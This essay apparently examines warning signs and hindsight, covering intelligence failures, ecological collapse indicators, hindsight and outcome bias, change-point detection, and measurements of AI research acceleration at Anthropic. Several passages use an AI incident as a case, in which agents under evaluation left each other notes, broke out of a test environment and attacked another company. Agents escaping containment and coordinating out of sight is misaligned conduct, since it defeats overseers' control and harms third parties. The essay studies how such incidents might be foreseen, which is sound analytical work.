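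Noise may not fully explain the failure. In *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, a once-confidential CIA article, Northridge blames a faulty stereotype of Japan. In terms of Bayes' rule, this would mean that officials started with too low a probability of an attack, so even signals free of noise might not have raised it enough. They were certainly aware of the scenario. Copple notes that US war games against Japan began with an air attack on Pearl Harbor, and an admiral in Hawaii had warned in December 1940 that an air strike there would probably be Japan's first blow. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but they call for different remedies, because filtering out noise wouldn't help an analyst who has already ruled out the correct answer.

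There was even more noise in 2001. Richard Clarke, who had run the Learjet exercise in 1998, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or probably hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. Also in 2001, Clarke warned of a truck bomb on Pennsylvania Avenue, which the Commission records as the terrorists' "weapon of choice". Acting on that warning would have protected the White House against a truck bomb, not a hijacked plane.

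### Are such failures inevitable?

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms decay after the crisis that prompted them. Most proposed remedies create new problems. For example, always planning for the worst case causes more false alarms, and leaders have no time to hear a devil's advocate on every question. Betts attributed the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology, and much less to analysts overlooking relevant data.

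In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always in the intelligence pipeline beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this less puzzling. If an organisation receives thousands of ambiguous reports, some will fit almost any event that later occurs, so their presence doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out in advance.

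Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested whether signals become more common before a failure. They studied roughly 45,000 US State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 to 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A language model converted each cable into numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm picked out cables that differed sharply from others sent around the same time. These unusual cables were no more common before the two crises than in the quiet years, and were even slightly more common in the first half of the period. Some from 1974 and 1975 described instability in the Afghan government and would look prophetic if it had fallen the next month, but it survived until 1978.

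The test is crude because an unusual cable is not necessarily important. One of the strongest outliers concerned the trade in dried apricots. Kern and colleagues also had only diplomatic cables, whereas analysts at the time could combine these with secret sources. When the researchers looked instead for shifts in the cables' overall content, they found more shifts as the crises approached, though none was exceptional. The study is still more informative than another list of missed signals, because it examines the years in which nothing happened.

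Some failures did have strong and specific warnings. More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israeli intelligence had a report of the group's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall". Copple recounts that officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". The plan was far more specific than general hostility, and Israel could tell from it which preparations to look for. It didn't prove that an attack was coming, since armed groups presumably write more plans than they carry out. Copple also cites research which found that US intelligence gave unambiguous warnings of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence leaders were pursuing policies that conflicted with those warnings.

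Afghanistan therefore appears on both sides of the argument, partly because people disagree about what counts as the event. Kern and colleagues quote Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, who said that officials had foreseen the growing Soviet involvement well in advance. Another intelligence veteran called the invasion a failure of warning because its size surprised policymakers, who had expected gradual intervention. Officials had good warning that the Soviets would do more, but poor warning that 30,000 troops would cross the border at Christmas.

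These cases are a serious objection to the idea that signals are always lost in noise, but less of one to Betts, who had written that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The cases also don't support the view that warning is hopeless. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and on 19 February 2022, days before it began, they could see field hospitals going up near the border. A good warning sign rarely appears when nothing is wrong. Armies gather troops for many exercises but probably set up field hospitals for far fewer of them, so the hospitals were much stronger evidence of an invasion.

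### Collapses that seem to have been predictable

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that would work across many kinds of system. Lakes, fisheries and coral reefs can change gradually for years and then collapse. A ball in a bowl is a common illustration of why there might be a warning. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back to the middle after each small push. This slower recovery, called *critical slowing down*, should make each measurement of the system resemble the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation) and make values stray further from the average (rising variance).

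Researchers often tested these indicators on historical collapses, and Boettiger and Hastings showed how this can mislead. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so there was no loss of stability to detect. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. They cut each record off just before the collapse and measured whether variance and autocorrelation had been rising. Many of the collapsed populations showed a significantly stronger rise than identical populations that had survived.

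This happens because a population that collapses by bad luck must fall quickly, before conditions push it back towards its normal size. A rapid run of losses produces values that are close to their neighbours and far from the average, which is what the indicators measure. Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse doesn't make the warning correct, because at the time of the forecast the populations were still likely to recover. Others could have had similar runs of bad luck and recovered, but nobody would include those in a collection of historical collapses. A sequel, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), states explicitly that any large chance deviation can give the same misleading pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

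A more demanding method fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the data and detected no false decline in any of the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings caution that it could still make this error. They prefer to run experiments with many copies of the same system and analyse all of them, including those that survive.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) later showed, in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, that fairly simple ecological models can collapse without any rise in the usual indicators. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo such a transition. The indicators may still be useful for well-understood systems, but they are not reliable warnings for systems in general.

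*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) makes a comparison that historical tests leave out, between bee colonies that later collapsed and colonies that survived. The temperature indicators did not distinguish the two groups well enough for a beekeeper to act on them.

### What a post-mortem of an AI incident should count

A post-mortem, like the historical tests, starts with a case chosen for its outcome. Investigators take a run that ended in a break-in, search the records leading up to it, and find agents leaving each other notes. To learn how much the notes meant, they also need to search runs that ended harmlessly. Suppose notes turn up before 90% of break-ins but also in 60% of harmless runs. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so finding notes raises a break-in risk of one in 1,000 to only 1.5 in 1,000. If notes turn up in just 1%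 of harmless runs, the ratio is 90 and the risk rises to about 8%.

Serious incidents are too rare to give a good estimate of how often a sign precedes them. Harmless runs are plentiful, however, so a company can measure its false alarm rate before anything goes wrong. It would need to search a random sample of those runs as thoroughly as it would search one that ended badly, preferably using reviewers who don't know how each run ended. Investigators who spend weeks on one run and minutes on each of the others will find more oddities in the run they studied longest, whatever happened in it.

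The comparison runs should also involve similar models and tasks. If an older model could not have broken out, a thousand harmless runs by it are weak evidence of how often the same behaviour is harmless in a model that can. A thousand runs by copies of one agent in one test environment are also not a thousand independent cases, because a single change to the environment could alter them all.

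## How knowing the outcome changes the memory of the evidence

Even with good figures on harmless runs, investigators have to work out how the evidence looked to the people who had it at the time. This is hard for anyone who knows what happened next, including those people. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. Suppose an engineer estimates in May that a model has a 10% chance of escaping its test environment, and it escapes in July. The engineer may remember the estimate as 40%, believe that an escape was bound to happen in such a poorly secured environment, or believe that they could have seen it coming. A note from May would correct the false memory but not necessarily the other two beliefs.

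### One war with four endings

The classic experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage gave each side some advantages. The British faced only about 12,000 Gurkha fighters, but the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, not in mountains. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that reported a different ending to each group as fact, so three of them received a false ending.

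Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average. The average was 57% among those who read that the British had won and 30% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several classes. In all 24, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

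The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students who read that the British won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Someone reading a log after a break-in is probably affected in the same way, because a note between two agents looks much more relevant when the reader knows that a break-in followed.

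It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome. If someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn of unknown contents, and then another blue one, the last draw is evidence that the urn holds more blue balls than red. A reader might likewise learn something about mountain warfare from news of a Gurkha victory. The bias is failing to notice how much the news has changed one's mind. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending. They still gave the reported ending a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. When another class tried to guess the answers of uninformed students, knowing the ending shifted their guesses by 8.7 points.

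### What forecasters remember

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked about 120 of the students to recall their estimates and to say which events had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. According to the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, students typically remembered a forecast of 20% as about 61%. Memory changed much less for events that had not happened, where only 57% of students erred in the expected direction, towards lower probabilities.

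Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally rated as impossible had occurred. Almost none of these big surprises remained in the forecasts as they remembered them. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, part of the CIA, sees the same pattern in intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by events they have been following.

Misremembering a forecast makes it harder to learn from a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it came, and now remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to be ready for any event with a 50% chance, and will be just as unprepared for the next event they give a 30% chance. If they had remembered accurately, they would have learned something more useful, that the evidence was poor and more surprises were likely.

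People may also misremember when they became worried. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which participants repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was as a scene unfolded, and later tried to reconstruct their estimates. They remembered quite accurately how their confidence had grown, but placed each increase too early. The scenes lasted less than a minute, so the result may not apply to months of work on AI. If it does, a team that became alarmed in June could remember being alarmed in May, and so overestimate how much warning it had.

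### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35.

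If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than one who doesn't. Without any bias, the figure would be 50%. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. The average may therefore somewhat overstate the bias in a review of an actual incident.

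Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which readers try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an effect size (d) of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a d of 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failed replication, from 2024.

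The bias is probably real but moderate, and it seems to depend a good deal on the material and the participants. It may well affect someone who criticises a decision after the event, but an average effect of this size is a poor reason to dismiss what any particular critic says.

### Blaming a decision for its outcome

*Outcome bias* is a related error in which people judge the same decision more harshly when it ended badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

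The students knew the risk in both versions, so they did not have to guess how likely death had seemed beforehand. Those Baron and Hershey asked also agreed that the outcome should not count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found effects of d = 0.77 to 1.1. Even participants who said outcomes should not matter showed an effect of 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise.

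Outcomes count as evidence when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space shuttle accident, which is a reasonable first reason to suspect that someone decided badly. Likewise, until OpenAI publishes what its on-call staff checked in June 2026, the break-in is some evidence that they checked too little.

In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over the earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, suspect that the court assumed the group knew more than it did. Higher courts later cleared the scientists but upheld a shorter sentence for the official, who had publicly reassured residents before the earthquake. Judges could assess that reassurance against what he knew when he gave it, so it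 was a much fairer basis for blame than the failure to predict an earthquake.

Excessive blame also leads people to draw the wrong lessons. Roese and Vohs warn that people often settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, usually something a particular person did, and stop looking for other causes. An organisation might then discipline an engineer and leave a badly designed alert system in place. Employees who expect to be disciplined may become reluctant to try anything new.

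Good outcomes can make decisions look better than they were. If a company lets 100 suspicious runs continue and 99 end harmlessly, outcome bias will make the decision look sound in those 99 cases and terrible in the other, even if the staff reasoned the same way each time. Near misses are especially easy to misread, because people can take the lack of harm as a sign that someone judged the risk well.

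The way investigators present an incident also affects hindsight bias. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people who learned about a traffic accident from a computer animation showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who learned about it from text and a diagram. A tidy timeline of an AI incident may have a similar effect, particularly if it leaves out everything that turned out not to matter.

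### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect", though helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might help. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between bias and expertise. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts do better in fields with frequent, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting. Dangerous AI incidents are still too rare and too varied to provide much feedback of that kind.

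The best-supported technique for reducing hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias after learning the right one, although some bias remained. Two or three alternatives seem to be enough. People asked for ten find the task difficult and may take this as a sign that no other outcome was plausible, which makes the bias worse.

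Roese and Vohs call considering alternative outcomes "consistently effective", but the larger analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias showed no smaller effects than other studies. The findings may differ partly because the larger analysis pooled many methods, including some that probably don't work. Still, incident reviewers who have spent ten minutes on alternative outcomes should not assume that they have removed the bias.

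Hindsight bias may be hard to remove because it accompanies useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports that people misremembered their earlier estimates even after learning only about other objects of the same kind, and that they also became better at estimating new objects. If the bias is partly a by-product of learning, removing that cause would mean giving up the learning too.

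A dated written forecast avoids the problem of memory, but only if someone keeps it and reviewers read it. Students who had written down predictions about Nixon's trips were no better at reconstructing their earlier views than classmates who had never made any. Even with a record, a reviewer may think the outcome was inevitable, or blame a forecaster who sensibly gave a 10% chance to something that then happened.

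Where nobody made a forecast, collecting people's accounts early helps, since the bias grows with time. Roese and Vohs suggest the best moment may be a few hours after the event, once emotions have settled. Investigators could ask each person separately what they had expected, before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

Hindsight bias is familiar enough to be used as a defence, as when OpenAI wrote that it saw the importance of early signals "with the benefit of hindsight". Some evidence suggests that people's motives affect how foreseeable they say a failure was. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had control over a failure tend to say that they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew. A company may therefore underestimate how foreseeable an incident was, while its critics may overestimate it.

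Psychologists can also be too quick to diagnose the bias. The day after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, Michael Brown, head of the US disaster agency FEMA, recalled his feelings from the day before: "I knew in my gut this was the bad one." Bernstein et al. (2011) present this as an example of hindsight bias. The remark alone doesn't establish bias, because an official who really had recognised the danger would say the same thing. Checking Brown's recollection would require knowing what he said before the storm.

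A dated record is the best evidence that people could have recognised a sign at the time. It should also contain a prediction specific enough to be wrong. "AI agents may cause trouble" would fit almost any incident, but "agents in this test will use the package store to reach the internet" could turn out to be false, and colleagues would know what to check. Even a specific prediction is weak evidence if its author made hundreds of others, so a reviewer needs to see the failed ones too.

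A warning counts for more if someone acted on it to their own disadvantage, for example by refusing to approve a launch. People act on few of the risks they complain about, so the action suggests that this sign stood out from the usual ones. The engineers who warned about Challenger's seals meet all these tests, since they named the part and the cause and argued against launching in the cold. If nobody dissented, that is weaker evidence that the sign did not stand out, because staff may have had other reasons to keep quiet.

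OpenAI's alert of 27 June meets only some of these conditions. The responders identified the agents' message board that day, but nobody is known to have predicted an attack on another company or tried to stop the evaluation. A reviewer therefore has little reason to criticise the staff for not foreseeing what would happen to Hugging Face, whatever the reviewer thinks of their advice to let the agents continue.

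The criteria are harder to apply to one's own past. Lukas Gloor, who wrote the 2024 post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, missed things about Covid as well as AI. He had expected a larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns, because he did not foresee how much people would voluntarily avoid infection. In effect, he had predicted that people would still go to restaurants as normal while hospitals were overflowing. Gloor thinks checking the forecast for such contradictions would have exposed the mistake.

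Gloor thinks a public awakening to AI like the one after ChatGPT's release became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, sometime between GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. He may be right, but he chose those dates after the event, and people tend to remember becoming confident earlier than they did. A forecast from 2020 that gave a probability for such an awakening would be better evidence.

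The reader who answered Gloor by citing publications from 2015 and 2018 also had a "distinct memory" of arguing online that commercial pressure made debates about AI escaping confinement irrelevant, but could not find those comments. The memory may be accurate, but other people can check what the reader had foreseen only in the publications. The reader concedes that even these missed details such as how companies would release their models.

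Gloor proposes asking now which early indicators would show that AI is departing from the expected path. If people wrote down and dated their answers, they could use them to guide monitoring, and later to check whether anyone had thought a particular sign important before the outcome was known.

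## How long it takes to see that progress has sped up

Someone who writes down in January that a doubling in the pace of AI progress would be a warning sign must still work out months later whether the pace has doubled. Even an honest observer with a perfect memory needs time to do this, because measurements of progress are noisy. Statisticians call the moment when the underlying rate changes the *change point*, and the time from then until a detection rule signals the change the *detection delay*. Much of the early work on detecting such changes was for factories, where an inspector wants to know quickly that a machine has slipped out of adjustment but doesn't want to keep stopping the line for false alarms.

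### Adding up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method for detecting a change in a rate, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Suppose an index of AI ability has been growing by 1 unit a month, and analysts want to know whether growth has risen to 2. Each monthly measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of measurements fall within 1 unit of the true rate. A reading of 1.5 is equally likely under either rate, while a higher reading is evidence that growth has risen and a lower one is evidence that it hasn't.

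The analysts therefore subtract 1.5 from each month's growth and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. When the total passes a limit they chose in advance, they report that growth has sped up. In this invented example, the true rate rises in month 4 and the limit is 2.85.

| Month | True rate | Measured growth | Growth minus 1.5 | Running total |
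|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.9 | +1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.2 | +0.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.3 | 2.9 |

The analysts report the change in month 8, after five months of faster growth. In hindsight, anyone can see from the table that the faster growth began in month 4. But at the end of that month the total was only 0.9, not much higher than the 0.6 that a lucky reading had produced in month 2, and it fell in month 5.

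With these numbers, growth minus 1.5 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures a sign's strength in Bayes' rule. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 2.85 means the readings since the last reset are about 17 times as probable under the new rate as under the old.

Without the reset, years of slow growth would build up a large negative total, which faster growth would have to cancel before anyone noticed the change. The reset also allows for a change that began in any month, because the total always reflects the starting date with the strongest evidence. Considering every possible date produces more false alarms, so the limit has to be higher than it would be for a single date fixed in advance. People who judge by eye where a graph bends are also choosing among many dates, but they seldom demand stronger evidence to make up for it.

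### What sets the delay

A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how the two are related when false alarms are rare. No rule can do much better in the worst case than this:

average delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

When the noise follows a bell curve, the information per observation is the square of the change in the growth rate, divided by twice the variance of the noise. For a rise from 1 to 2 with a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.5. If the analysts accept one false alarm per 100 months, the delay is the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6) divided by 0.5, or about nine months. Because the change is squared, halving the speed-up, so that growth rises only to 1.5, cuts the information to 0.125 and makes the delay four times as long, about 37 months.

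The formula is a first approximation that works best when false alarms are very rare, and one per 100 months is not very rare. A more exact calculation for CUSUM gives an average delay of about six months for the doubling and 15 months for the smaller speed-up. The formula is still a good guide to what lengthens the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only four or five months to the time it takes to detect a doubling, and doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the speed-up.

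A smaller speed-up isn't necessarily safer, because it goes unnoticed for longer. Using the more exact figures, the doubling has added about 6 units of growth beyond the old trend by the time the analysts report it, while the smaller speed-up has added about 7 by the time they report that.

It is harder to tell a real change from a lucky run in practice than in this example. The analysts in the example know the old rate, the new rate they are looking for and the size of the noise, and they get a reading every month. With real AI systems, companies release models at irregular intervals, testers keep changing the tests, and the old rate is an estimate from a limited number of models.

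### How economists date a recession

Economists have the same problem with recessions. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when they begin. On 1 December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed and Congress had approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. The committee waits deliberately because statistical agencies revise their figures for months and it doesn't want to withdraw a date. Many people knew well before December 2008 that the economy was in serious trouble, so the year's delay reflects the committee's very strict standard of proof.

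The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. Sahm wanted the signal to start automatic payments to households, which would make it a tripwire. Applied to the 2008 figures, the rule signals a recession within the first few months of the year.

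A faster rule risks more false alarms, and the Sahm rule seems to have produced one in 2024. When the government reported an unemployment rate of 4.3% for July, the three-month average was 0.53 percentage points above its earlier low. No recession followed, and the economy kept growing through the rest of the year. Sahm warned at the time that the rule might be overstating the danger, because some of the rise came not from layoffs but from more people looking for work, including recent immigrants.

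The rule had an excellent record for the recessions since 1970, but Sahm designed it knowing when those recessions began. Its first new tests were the pandemic recession of 2020, which was so abrupt that hardly any rule could have missed it, and the false alarm of 2024. Economists also have a big advantage over people who track AI, because the unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, with definitions that rarely change.

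### The speed-up that began in 2024

METR's *time horizon*, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, it revised its method and added more tasks, particularly long ones. For models released since 2023, its estimate of the doubling time fell from about 165 days to about 131. Progress looked faster largely because METR had measured the same period better.

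*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested for acceleration more formally. It used four measures: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score; a similar index for mathematics; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, to only the earlier data for each measure. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. This guards against choosing a curve only because it fits results that are already known.

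On the first three measures, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 rather than continued at a steady rate. Two straight lines usually fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

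WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably, so the result is weak evidence that progress did not speed up. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

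Epoch AI tested for the speed-up well over a year after it began. Others, including METR in March 2025, had suspected it earlier, but their suspicions didn't rule out the opposite view. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, notes that the faster trend began when many people were saying progress had hit a wall.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough measurement of an acceleration inside one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic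 gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Anthropic could also refuse requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

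Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

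The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other analyses, such as those that make different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The wider range therefore better describes what the index alone can establish, and METR's confidence in a figure near 2 must rest partly on other evidence.

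When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was comparatively slow, which would make any later improvement look larger. A company that is catching up with its rivals can double its pace while the best models in the field improve much more slowly.

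### A jump or a faster pace

A sudden improvement in one model can look like a faster trend. If ability jumped once and then kept improving at the old rate, forecasters should expect later advances a few months earlier than they had predicted. If the rate changed, the gap between the old forecast and reality will keep growing. The two possibilities look nearly identical until several more models have appeared.

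Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Outsiders who had only the released models lacked the observations that could distinguish a single jump from a faster pace.

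Progress may also have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with various trend lines. A line that jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before fit the scores quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. This is an informal exercise on few data points, and dprkay concedes that the pattern could be noise. But if dprkay is roughly right, the pace rose in steps, and the acceleration has no single start date.

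The choice of model version also affects the result. dprkay noticed that two internal models had the same dates as released ones, presumably because they were different versions of the same underlying model, and that their scores differed from those of the released models by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the new pace, that difference equals about three weeks of progress.

### How much of it is AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed thought hiring was the biggest factor.

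Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. The objection concerns research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for training the final model. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a good reason to buy more research compute to test them. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both would double the pace, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%.

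The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. If the company would have bought it anyway, Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to the truth. A regulator would want to know which is the case, because limits on computing power for experiments would slow progress by different amounts in the two cases.

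Readers cannot resolve this from METR's report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says METR's reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

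Secrecy adds to the detection delay because, in Lorden's formula, someone who gets more information from each observation needs fewer observations, and Anthropic's staff had far more information than anyone outside. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. Brinsa writes that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 times and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early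 warning threshold.

If the pace did change in October 2025, METR's public estimate came about 13 months later. The recession committee takes about as long, although its standard of proof is much stricter. METR had to assemble evidence that no statistical agency publishes, and for the last few months of that period Anthropic had not made public everything it knew.

### Todd's reading in spring 2026

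Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had tried to answer much the same question in the spring, soon after Mythos was announced. Mythos appeared to make about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but seemed roughly on trend on an estimate of its ECI score. A reader pointed out that both figures came from Anthropic's scores, and that the second converted them so that people could compare Mythos with other companies' models. The same results looked like a sharp acceleration compared with Anthropic's past progress, but like normal progress compared with the whole field. METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 showed the same split in November.

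Todd offered four explanations for the apparent jump:

1. It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
2. Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing.
3. Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on such tasks speed up for some time.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was now progressing about three times as fast.

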